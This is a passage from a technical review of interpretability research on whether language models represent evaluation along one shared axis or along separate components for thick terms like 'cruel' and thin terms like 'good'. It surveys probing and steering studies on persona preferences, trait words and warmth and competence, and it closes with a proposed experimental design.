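| Probe on the text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

Without a persona, harmful responses scored well below harmless ones. With the evil persona, harmful responses scored above harmless ones, but the gap was only about a quarter as large.

This counts against a fixed lexical valence, in which each word contributes the same amount whoever is speaking. Suppose the score of a response were

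score = sum of its words' valences + effect of the persona

Changing the persona changed the difference between the harmful and harmless scores, which had been −4.52, by 5.67. If the persona had raised or lowered both scores by the same amount, the difference would have stayed the same. The persona must therefore affect how the model represents harmful and harmless content, or at least how that content affects the model's preferences.

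The encoder's difference also changed, by 2.22, so a long prompt about cruelty can change the scores without changing what the model prefers. But a change of that size would have left Gemma's difference negative, at about −2.3. The two probes predict the same utilities but are applied to different models, so this comparison is only approximate. Another persona, Aura, who claims to have experiences but doesn't like harm, reduced the difference without reversing it.

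The reversal for harm is clear only in Gemma and only at the end of the response. When Gilg and colleagues read the vector after the request, or used Qwen, the evil persona brought the difference closer to zero without changing its sign. Results for the character's choices are also mixed. The ordinary probe's predictions for Damien Kross correlated with his preferences at −0.16 in the earlier report and +0.243 in the later paper. The later correlation is better than the −0.146 from assuming he shares the assistant's preferences, but it is still low.

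The vector might track agreement with the persona prompt instead of preference, since the prompt describes the character as liking harmful tasks. Gilg and colleagues argue against this, noting that steering can make the evil character choose a harmless task. Which account is right matters little for thick words such as *cruel*, whose meaning includes neither agreement with a prompt nor preference.

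The experiment also leaves open whether Gemma has a stable representation of the criticism in *cruel*. Damien Kross presumably knows that other people use the word to condemn, and that may be part of why he likes it. The model could represent this critical meaning along another direction that keeps its sign when the persona changes. Projecting *cruel* onto both the preference vector and a film-review sentiment direction, with and without the persona, would help test this.

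### Is preference one direction?

To test whether the preference vector is unique in Gemma, Gilg and colleagues repeatedly removed a probe's direction and trained a new probe. The new probes still predicted utilities well when the test tasks came from the same mix of topics as the training tasks. But predictions for topics left out of training collapsed after the first removal.

This resembles a shared component with topic-specific parts. The first direction contains most of what predicts preferences across maths, fiction and coding, while the later directions depend on the topic. Gilg and colleagues regard the later directions as topic-specific confounds, meaning descriptive content that happens to correlate with preference. They could be right, but an evaluative component that applied only to fiction would also fail to predict preferences in maths, so failure on new topics can't distinguish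 between the two explanations.

However, the second direction predicts the preferences of various personas almost as well as the first, with a median correlation of 0.55 compared with 0.58. So at least two perpendicular directions carry information about how preferences change with the persona.

Comparing the directions by cosine would also have been misleading. Gilg and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of seven personas, and the probes' weights had an average cosine of only 0.09. Yet each probe predicted every other persona's preferences better than expected from the similarity between the two personas' preferences. Separate probes for *cruel* and *wrong* could likewise have a low cosine even if both relied on much of the same evaluative information.

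Gemma can also choose between tasks without the preference vector. Removing it left the model's choice unchanged for 98% to 99% of task pairs. Oddly, removing random directions changed more choices. Adding the vector is enough to control choices, but the model can evidently make the same choices using other directions.

Whether personas share a preference direction may also depend on how a model acquires them. Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen to behave like a sadist, and also gave it a sadist persona prompt when they measured its preferences. The ordinary preference probe correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's preferences, and a probe trained on the sadist correlated at 0.05 with the ordinary preferences. The original direction therefore hardly reflects the fine-tuned model's preferences.

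### Being on the right track

A task can go well or badly whether or not its subject is pleasant or good. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a direction in Qwen3-8B that represents how likely the model's current approach is to succeed. They used 300 written conversations in which a player has to rewrite paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash. The researchers' value axis is the difference in average activation between the words before and after the point where a paragraph satisfies the rule, measured once the player has discovered it.

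Jiang and colleagues' axis predicts the model's confidence on competition maths problems. Steering towards high value makes the model less likely to stop and reconsider, and steering towards low value has the opposite effect. The researchers also ran an inverted test, which the work on the Valence-Assent Axis lacks. "Yes" had a higher projection than "no" when they asked whether an answer was correct, but a lower one when they asked whether it was incorrect. Their axis therefore doesn't simply represent an affirmative answer.

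They distinguish this direction from the desirability of a word. In one experiment they trained 50 copies of the model to choose a particular word from a list, such as *accordion*. When the word appeared in the model's own response, training raised the share of cases in which it ranked highest on the value axis from 21% to 36%, compared with about a quarter by chance. When the word appeared in the user's list, the share barely changed, from 19.3% to 20.2% in a subset of ten models. Steering an option along the value axis while the model read the list also didn't make the model choose it more often.

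A second direction behaved differently. It contrasts the paragraph after the player's first positive feedback with the paragraph that earned that feedback. Jiang and colleagues think it represents how good something is in general, or how likely it is to win approval. The preferred word moved up this direction in both the list and the response. Steering the word along this direction raised how often the model chose that word from 37.7% to 44.1%.

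Expected success and the appeal of an option are thus at least partly separate in Qwen3-8B. This counts against the idea that one axis represents everything positive, but the evidence is indirect because Jiang and colleagues don't report the cosine between the two directions. *Accordion* is also not an evaluative word. Training changed what the models preferred, but presumably not what the word meant.

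*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, by Han and colleagues, describes a maze experiment and reports that training with rewards and penalties uses a representation of how well the model is doing that already exists in the base model. The negative end of this representation aligns with negative emotion concepts, so the representations of doing badly and feeling bad may overlap in some models, even if those of success and desirability are distinct.

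### Words and verdicts

Only Lu, Song and Wang's word pairs include thick terms. If their average result holds for the pair *kind* and *cruel*, a direction derived from a model's opinions also affects the choice between these two words. That would count against the hypothesis that each thick term has an entirely separate evaluative component. *Cruel* could still have a component of its own as well, since steering can act on the part a word shares with others without revealing what else the word contains.

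The other experiments measure endorsement, such as a model's agreement with a claim, preference for a task or expectation of success. They don't isolate the evaluative meaning of a word. Steering headline judgements with an axis derived from political opinions may be another case of one assessment affecting an unrelated rating, as moral content affected ratings of grammar and price.

There is also a general reason to expect a single direction in experiments of this kind. A model that has to answer A or B must reduce all the information it uses to one difference between the two options. It could do this with a single evaluation common to all evaluative words, or by combining many separate evaluations at the end. In either case, we should expect a common axis just before the answer.

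## Evidence from character words and a direct test of thick against thin terms

Many words that describe character, such as *generous*, *cruel* and *lazy*, are thick terms. Several studies look at how language models arrange large numbers of these words, but none compares the words with *good* and *wrong*. A study of ordinary English makes that comparison, and its word lists would be a good starting point for a test on models.

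### Thick and thin adjectives in ordinary English

Reuter and colleagues wanted to identify evaluative adjectives with less reliance on philosophers' intuitions. They proposed that *truly* and *really* often stress the evaluative side of an adjective. "Truly courageous" sounds natural, for example, while "truly sunny" sounds odd. For each of 45 adjectives, they calculated the share of its uses in the Corpus of Contemporary American English that follow *truly* and the share that follow *really*. They scaled each set of shares to average 1 across the 45 words, then used the mean of an adjective's two scaled values to measure its evaluative intensity.

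The table gives the averages for the five groups. The value-associated group contains words like *sunny*, which have pleasant or unpleasant associations but aren't normally used to evaluate. The last column shows the control, which is how often *very* comes before the adjective.

| Group | Examples | Words | Evaluative intensity | "Very" per 1,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin | good, awful | 6 | 2.31 | 11.1 |
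| Thick, non-moral | delicious, stupid | 10 | 1.75 | 15.5 |
| Thick, moral | generous, cruel | 10 | 0.99 | 28.4 |
| Value-associated | sunny, homeless | 10 | 0.25 | 9.1 |
| Descriptive | wooden, loud | 9 | 0.22 | 14.1 |

Sentiment doesn't explain the gap in evaluative intensity between thick and value-associated words. Their average absolute scores in a sentiment dictionary are close, at 0.56 for thick words and 0.49 for value-associated words, but the thick words have at least four times the evaluative intensity. A general tendency to intensify some adjectives more than others doesn't explain the gap either, because how often *very* modifies an adjective is unrelated to the measure (r = 0.03).

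After Reuter and colleagues set aside *awful* and *disgusting* as outliers, a simple classifier using only this measure correctly sorted 39 of 43 words into evaluative and non-evaluative. It wrongly classified *rich* and *loud* as evaluative, and *friendly* and *cruel* as non-evaluative. *Cruel*, a standard example of a thick term in philosophy, narrowly missed the boundary, which fell between its intensity of 0.56 and the 0.57 of *rich*.

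Other individual scores are also questionable. *Happy* scores 2.26, more than *good* at 1.72, although calling someone happy doesn't usually praise them. *Lewd*, which Gibbard thinks expresses its own kind of censure, scores 0.25, and the classifier gives it only an 8% chance of being evaluative. *Generous* scores 0.63 in the main corpus but 1.51 on Reddit. The measure is therefore more useful for comparing groups than for ranking words.

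It is also much better at separating evaluative from non-evaluative words than thin from thick ones. When Reuter and colleagues tried to predict all five groups, accuracy fell to 53.5%, and 80% of the thin words were misclassified as non-moral thick words. Moral thick words do have a lower average than thin words. Reuter and colleagues suggest that people stress how good or bad something is more often when the word conveys nothing else. If models learn this pattern, *generous* might lie less far along an evaluative direction than *great* because its evaluation is weaker. A shorter projection alone would not show that the rest of the word's evaluation lies in another direction.

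Sentiment scores do far worse at this task. In *Why are reckless socks not (more of) a thing?*, Baumgartner (2022) used the fact that adjectives joined by *and* tend to have similar sentiment. For each of the same 45 adjectives, Baumgartner collected Reddit comments containing phrases such as "generous and friendly" and looked up the sentiment of the partner word. Across 18,301 sentences, the partner's sentiment and whether the phrase described a living thing predicted whether the adjective was evaluative with 61% to 62% accuracy, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common class. A single partner word is weak evidence, but this is another reason to doubt that a direction that predicts sentiment must represent evaluation.

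Baumgartner also found that adjectives describing living things were more likely to be evaluative. *Reckless*, for example, often describes drivers but rarely describes objects. If an experiment compared a model's representations of *cruel* people and *wooden* tables, an apparent difference in evaluation could therefore be only the difference between people and furniture.

Human annotators have also applied the distinction between thin and thick to whole comments. In *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus*, at least three trained annotators labelled each of 16,123 comments for six moral domains, such as care and loyalty, and for "thin morality", a moral judgement or concern that doesn't clearly refer to any of the six.

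These labels would let researchers compare a model's activations on thin and thick moral comments in natural writing. But the thin label doesn't record whether a comment praises or condemns, so a probe trained on it might detect only that a comment is about morality. The sampling could also blur the contrast, because half of the comments were chosen for their similarity to words associated with the moral foundations. Even comments with the thin label may therefore contain more thick vocabulary than usual.

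### Clusters and factors among trait words

If one evaluative component dominated the meaning of character words, a model should arrange them mainly from bad to good. Bouguettaya and Stuart (2025), in *Machine learning methods fail to provide cohesive atheoretical construction of personality traits*, report something like this. They used a sentence-embedding model to embed 2,818 trait adjectives and sorted them into six clusters. The words in the tightest cluster had an average cosine similarity of 0.70 with its centre, and the most typical were *unlovable*, *unattractive*, *incompetent*, *unintelligent* and *unlikable*. Bouguettaya and Stuart conclude that a negative dimension organises the trait words.

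However, all five of those words begin with a negative prefix. Bouguettaya and Stuart think that basic features of the words drove the result, so the cluster might reflect spelling or word formation as much as criticism. Clustering also doesn't produce an axis, so it can't show how much of the meaning of *unlikable* would remain after removing a general evaluative component.

Clustering the adjectives as they appear in Reddit comments separated negative words into more than one group. One group contained *upset*, *angry* and *unhappy*, and another contained antagonistic words that matched questionnaire items about teasing and interrupting people. The split resembles the difference between unpleasant feelings and blameworthy behaviour, which a single line from bad to good would not capture.

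Other studies of trait words differ on whether the largest factor is a general evaluative one. Bouguettaya and Stuart describe a 2025 study by van der Linden and colleagues, who used language models to analyse a large collection of internet text. The largest factor in that study ran from socially undesirable to desirable traits and was nearly identical to the evaluation factor that psychologists had found in human ratings. By contrast, *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models* (2024) reports dimensions that resemble the Big Five personality traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness). Its third dimension groups *kind*, *helpful* and *generous*, while *nervous* and *anxious* define its fourth. Praise for different virtues seems to form one large factor or several smaller ones depending on the method.

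### Traits that a model acts out

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, derived directions for 240 traits from how models behave. They instructed Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to show or avoid a trait, and asked them questions that might bring it out. The direction for each trait is the average activation over responses that show it minus the average over responses that show the opposite.

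In Gemma and Qwen, the first principal component of these vectors runs from calm, methodical and conscientious traits to edgy and mercurial ones. This isn't quite a scale from good to bad, since *whimsical* and *goofy* are near the *mercurial* end in Gemma. Llama's component is closer to such a scale, running from *diplomatic* and *supportive* to *petty* and *bitter*. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues think the component mainly reflects how similar a trait is to the model's usual behaviour as an assistant. Companies train assistants to be helpful and pleasant, so this similarity would partly overlap with goodness.

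The first component also leaves much of the variance unexplained. It takes four components to account for 70% of the variance in Gemma and Qwen, and seven in Llama. *Benevolent* and *callous* are at opposite ends of Qwen's third component, so at least part of the contrast between them lies outside the first. But the third component isn't purely evaluative either, because *erudite* is at the same end as *callous*.

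These vectors are weak evidence about the meanings of words. A model can give a callous answer without calling anyone callous or using the word. The vectors could differ because callous and benevolent answers have different content, even if the two words expressed the same kind of evaluation.

Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, tested their directions on adjectives. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer a personality questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, which gave every character a score on each of the Big Five traits. They recorded the model's activations as it prepared to answer other questions in character, and used linear regression to find a direction for each trait. The five directions were nearly at right angles to one another. In the middle and late layers, each direction clearly separated adjectives for the high end of its trait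 from adjectives for the low end.

This seems to count against a large shared component. Agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability are all generally seen as good, so a common evaluative component should have given their directions clearly positive cosines. But each trait had ten questions with five possible answers, which allows only 41 totals, and Frising and Balcells averaged the activations of characters with the same score. Each regression therefore probably had no more than 41 points in a space of 8,192 dimensions, and errors in the weights would tend to lower the cosines. The preference probes for different personas in Gemma also had cosines near zero, even though each probe predicted the other personas' preferences.

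A better test would check whether the direction for agreeableness also separates *hardworking* from *lazy*. If it did, even after researchers controlled for any tendency of agreeable characters to be hardworking, the two traits would share an evaluative component despite the low cosine. Frising and Balcells found that the direction of greatest variance was similar for every trait but contained no information about how strongly a character had the trait, so it cannot replace this test.

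### Warmth and competence

Social psychologists place the compliments *friendly* and *intelligent* on separate dimensions, warmth and competence. Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Artificial Impressions*, looked for both dimensions in three models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, two Llama and one OLMo. They had each model write messages from users with every combination of traits, including mixed ones such as *caring* and *unintelligent*, using 131 warmth words and 104 competence words. They then trained linear probes to recover each trait from the model's activations on these messages.

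The mixed combinations make this a useful test of a single axis. If a model gave each message only one score, from bad to good, messages from warm and competent users would score highest, those from cold and incompetent users lowest, and the two mixed kinds somewhere between. In the simplest case, each of the four kinds has a single position on the scale. If warmth then affects the score more than competence does, one cut-off can separate warm from cold users perfectly, but the best cut-off for competence gets only 75% right, because one of the mixed kinds is always on the wrong side. If competence affects the score more, the 75% limit applies to warmth instead.

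The actual accuracies were 80% to 90% for warmth and 75% to 85% for competence. At least some of the models must therefore have more than one score for each message. But the additional information may not be evaluative. For example, messages from incompetent users often contained spelling mistakes, and a probe could use those even if the model didn't represent incompetence as a distinct way of being bad.

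Deas and McKeown also applied the two probes to messages from real users. Both warmth and competence predicted better responses in all three models, but they differed on hedging (phrases that express uncertainty). Higher competence predicted less hedging in every model, while warmth predicted less in one model, more in another, and had no significant relation to it in the third. A general good–bad component could explain why both probes predicted quality, but not why they differed on hedging. The probes' accuracies don't show how much the two directions overlap, so the size of any such component is unclear.

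### The nearest experiment so far

No published study appears to have fitted an axis to thin words alone and then projected thick words onto it. The closest is *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, in which Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline built 28 scales, including *good*–*bad* and *kind*–*cruel*. Each scale is the average difference between the embeddings of the opposite words in ten pairs. They used only each word's starting embedding, before any layer has processed it.

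Projections of 301 common words onto every scale in three Gemma 3 models correlated at 0.3 to 0.7 with ratings of the same words by about 1,750 Americans. The first principal component of the projections was clearly evaluative, and *good*–*bad* contributed most to it in all three models. The first three components accounted for 40% to 55% of the variance, compared with about 11% for 28 unrelated scales. Roughly half the variance therefore lies outside these three components, although part of that may be noise.

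Projections can correlate because of which words were chosen, so the cosines between the scales are more informative. Many are below 0.05, but many others are between 0.1 and 0.3. They closely follow the pattern in the human ratings (r = 0.76), so the overlaps reflect meaning and not just the limited space in the model. As the earlier arithmetic showed, cosines this low are compatible with a shared component that makes up a substantial part of each scale, but they could also arise without one. Scales such as *fast*–*slow* would probably share little evaluation anyway.

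Kozlowski and colleagues also changed the representations of words and then asked the models about those words. For example, they moved *winter* towards *beautiful* and asked whether the model associated it more with *kind* or *cruel*. As mentioned earlier, side effects like this on a second scale grow with the cosine between the two scales. In the smallest model, they averaged 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs of scales. The overlaps between scales therefore affect the models' answers about words.

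The experiment still doesn't answer the question about thick terms. The *kind*–*cruel* scale contains the descriptive difference between kindness and cruelty as well as the evaluative one, and the study doesn't test whether the part of this scale that lies outside *good*–*bad* is evaluative. It also uses only starting embeddings, so it can't show how the model represents *cruel* in a sentence.

*TOPol* (2025), a study of directions in review text, offers one possible example of an evaluative remainder. For reviews on one topic, it found an axis associated with *excellent*, *wonderful* and *comprehensive* that seems to measure how good something is as a reference work. This axis had a cosine of only 0.034 with the direction derived from star ratings on the same topic, and the study concludes that evaluative language isn't confined to a single direction. But this is one axis that the researchers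 checked by hand, and *comprehensive* also describes what a reference work contains, so the axis may partly measure coverage.

### A direct test

Researchers could combine existing methods to compare thick and thin terms directly. The table shows what each of the three hypotheses predicts at each step. The "thin axis" is a direction fitted only to thin words, and the "remainder" is what is left of a thick word's activation after removing that direction.

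| Step | One shared axis | A separate component for each term | Shared plus specific components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare thick words with value-associated words that are equally pleasant | Thick words lie further along the thin axis | No consistent difference | Thick words lie further along the thin axis |
| Repeat in other neutral sentences | Similar results | Similar results | Similar results |
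| Project thin words left out of the fitting | Praise and criticism separate | Praise and criticism separate | Praise and criticism separate |
| Project thick words | They separate, and lie as far along as thin words of equal strength | They don't separate | They separate, but often lie less far along |
| Predict the evaluation of new thick words from the remainder | Chance | Chance | Above chance if related words share a component |
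| Change the evaluation of one word in context | Only the projection changes | Only the remainder changes | Both change |
| Project *delicious* and *disgusting* | They lie on the thin axis, like *kind* and *cruel* | They don't lie on it | They lie partly on it |
| Steer along the thin axis | Ratings of cruelty move as much as ratings of wrongness | Ratings of cruelty don't move | Ratings of cruelty move less |

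The test takes its thin, thick, value-associated and descriptive words from Reuter and colleagues' groups. Matching thick and value-associated words on pleasantness keeps researchers from mistaking a pleasant association for approval. For example, *diligent* and *young* both score +0.32 in the sentiment dictionary, and *careless* and *empty* both score −0.33. If *young* lies as far along the thin axis as *diligent*, and the same is true of other matched pairs, the axis probably measures pleasantness.

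The words should also match on arousal, because *vicious* is more intense than *bad*, and on frequency, because activations can reflect how common a word is. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) cites human ratings of valence and arousal for thousands of English words, so matching on both ratings is practical. Descriptive words such as *short* can't match *cruel* on valence, but they show where neutral words fall on the axis.

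Each adjective would go into the same simple sentences, such as "My neighbour is ___," so that the surrounding words don't supply the evaluation. Every adjective should be one that people use to describe a person, so *young* and *rich* would be better value-associated words than *sunny*. Otherwise the results could reflect the difference between living and non-living things that Baumgartner found.

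The test could use many neutral templates, since any single sentence might have peculiarities that affect the result. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) took 30,000 templates from old books and used a language model to write matching sentences with and without a concept such as envy. The test should not ask the model for a verdict at this stage, because preparing to answer can create a common direction.

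**Fitting the thin axis.** If the words used to fit the axis included *kind* and *cruel*, the axis would pick up their descriptive content, and other words about helping and hurting would align with it because of that content rather than their valence. Using only thin words avoids this circularity, but English has few of them, and Reuter and colleagues list six. The number matters because *Emo-H2A* (2026), which builds valence axes to control a robot's face, finds that the quality of an axis depends on how many words define it. Some of its tests use 50.

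With so few thin words, the axis will be quite noisy. Researchers can check it by refitting it without one thin word at a time and testing whether the omitted word falls on the correct side, as *Discovering Differences in the Representation of People using Contextualized Semantic Axes* (2022) does for adjectives in general. In that paper, the average cosines between the omitted adjectives and their axes are only about 0.1, so a low cosine for *cruel* would mean little on its own.

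Thin words left out of the fitting provide a fairer standard. Let v be the true thin axis, v̂ the fitted one, and c the cosine between them. If the error in v̂ is unrelated to a word's evaluative contrast e_w, then

cos(e_w, v̂) ≈ c · cos(e_w, v)

The noise reduces the cosines for *cruel* and for an omitted thin word such as *terrible* by the same factor c. Their ratio is more informative than either cosine alone because c cancels.

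If projecting the thick words onto the fitted direction clearly separated *generous* and *brave* from *cruel* and *cowardly*, that would be strong evidence against fully separate components. The result could not be circular, because none of the thick words would have been used to fit the direction. To distinguish the other two hypotheses, researchers would need human ratings of how strongly each word praises or criticises, so that they could compare *cruel* with a thin word of about the same strength.

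The test needs separate results for positive and negative words. Reuter and colleagues cite earlier survey research in which people could cancel the evaluation in positive thick terms more easily than in negative ones. If *generous* has a smaller projection on the valence direction than *cruel*, it may be because its evaluation is easier to cancel.

**Testing the remainder.** A classifier could try to predict whether new thick words praise or criticise, using only what remains after removing the thin axis. To keep it from succeeding through description alone, the new words should include more sets like *thrifty* and *extravagant*, in which description and evaluation come apart:

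| | Praise | Criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts risk | brave | reckless |
| Avoids risk | prudent | cowardly |

If the remainder is about danger, it will group *brave* with *reckless*. If it is evaluative, it will group *brave* with *prudent*.

A classifier trained on a few hundred words in thousands of dimensions could also fit almost any labels. To check for this, Abdelwahab and colleagues reduced the activations to fewer than 80 dimensions, which lost little accuracy, and retrained their probes with random labels to see whether performance collapsed.

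As with the nine-story emotion direction, removing an imperfect estimate of the thin axis could leave some of the shared evaluation behind. If a classifier trained on the remainders of thick words also separates *good* from *bad*, some of the shared axis has probably survived, because a component specific to certain thick words should not help classify thin ones.

This procedure would still miss a component that belongs to only one word. Researchers could look for one using Blackburn's example of *frugal*, which can express praise or criticism depending on the sentence, and test whether the difference between the two uses lies along the thin axis. Few words change so easily, however. It would be hard, for example, to write a natural sentence in which *cruel* expressed praise.

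Reuter and colleagues classify *delicious* and *disgusting* as thick but non-moral. Including these words prevents researchers from mistaking a general evaluative axis for a moral one, or the reverse. Because the words need different sentences, such as "The soup is ___", researchers should fit the thin axis twice, using *good* and *bad* in sentences about neighbours and then in sentences about soups.

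If goodness is the same in neighbours and soups, as Moore thought, the two thin axes should be nearly parallel. Von Wright's view predicts a lower cosine. In that case, *cruel* might lie along the neighbour axis and *disgusting* along the soup axis. This would be a fourth possibility, in which moral thick terms share an axis with moral uses of *good* and *bad* but not with every kind of praise.

**Steering judgements.** The previous steps could all succeed even if the model never used the thin axis to decide whether something was cruel. To test whether it does, researchers could give it a borderline case, such as a man who leaves his dog outside on a cold night, and add the thin axis to the activations at the words describing what he did. The model would then rate how cruel the act was, how wrong it was and how cold the dog got. If the coldness rating also changes, the axis contains descriptive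 information or the steering is too strong. Asking how kind the act was would help rule out a general tendency to give higher or lower numbers.

Bravery provides a stricter control, because an act without risk can't be brave. Steering towards *good* might make the model rate a large online donation as braver, even though the donor was safe. That would mean steering makes the model apply any positive word more readily. Kozlowski and colleagues' result for *winter* suggests this could happen, since moving the word towards *beautiful* made models more likely to associate it with *kind*, even though a season can't literally be kind.

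Researchers could also steer only at the words that name the goal of a risky act. On Elstein and Hurka's analysis, an act is courageous only if its goal is worth the danger. Suppose a woman runs into a burning house to save a box of letters. Making the letters seem more valuable should then raise the model's rating of her bravery, and making them seem worthless should lead it to rate her as reckless, even though the fire is equally dangerous. If the ratings followed this pattern, the model would be using thin evaluation to determine whether *brave* applies, as well as to represent the word as praise.
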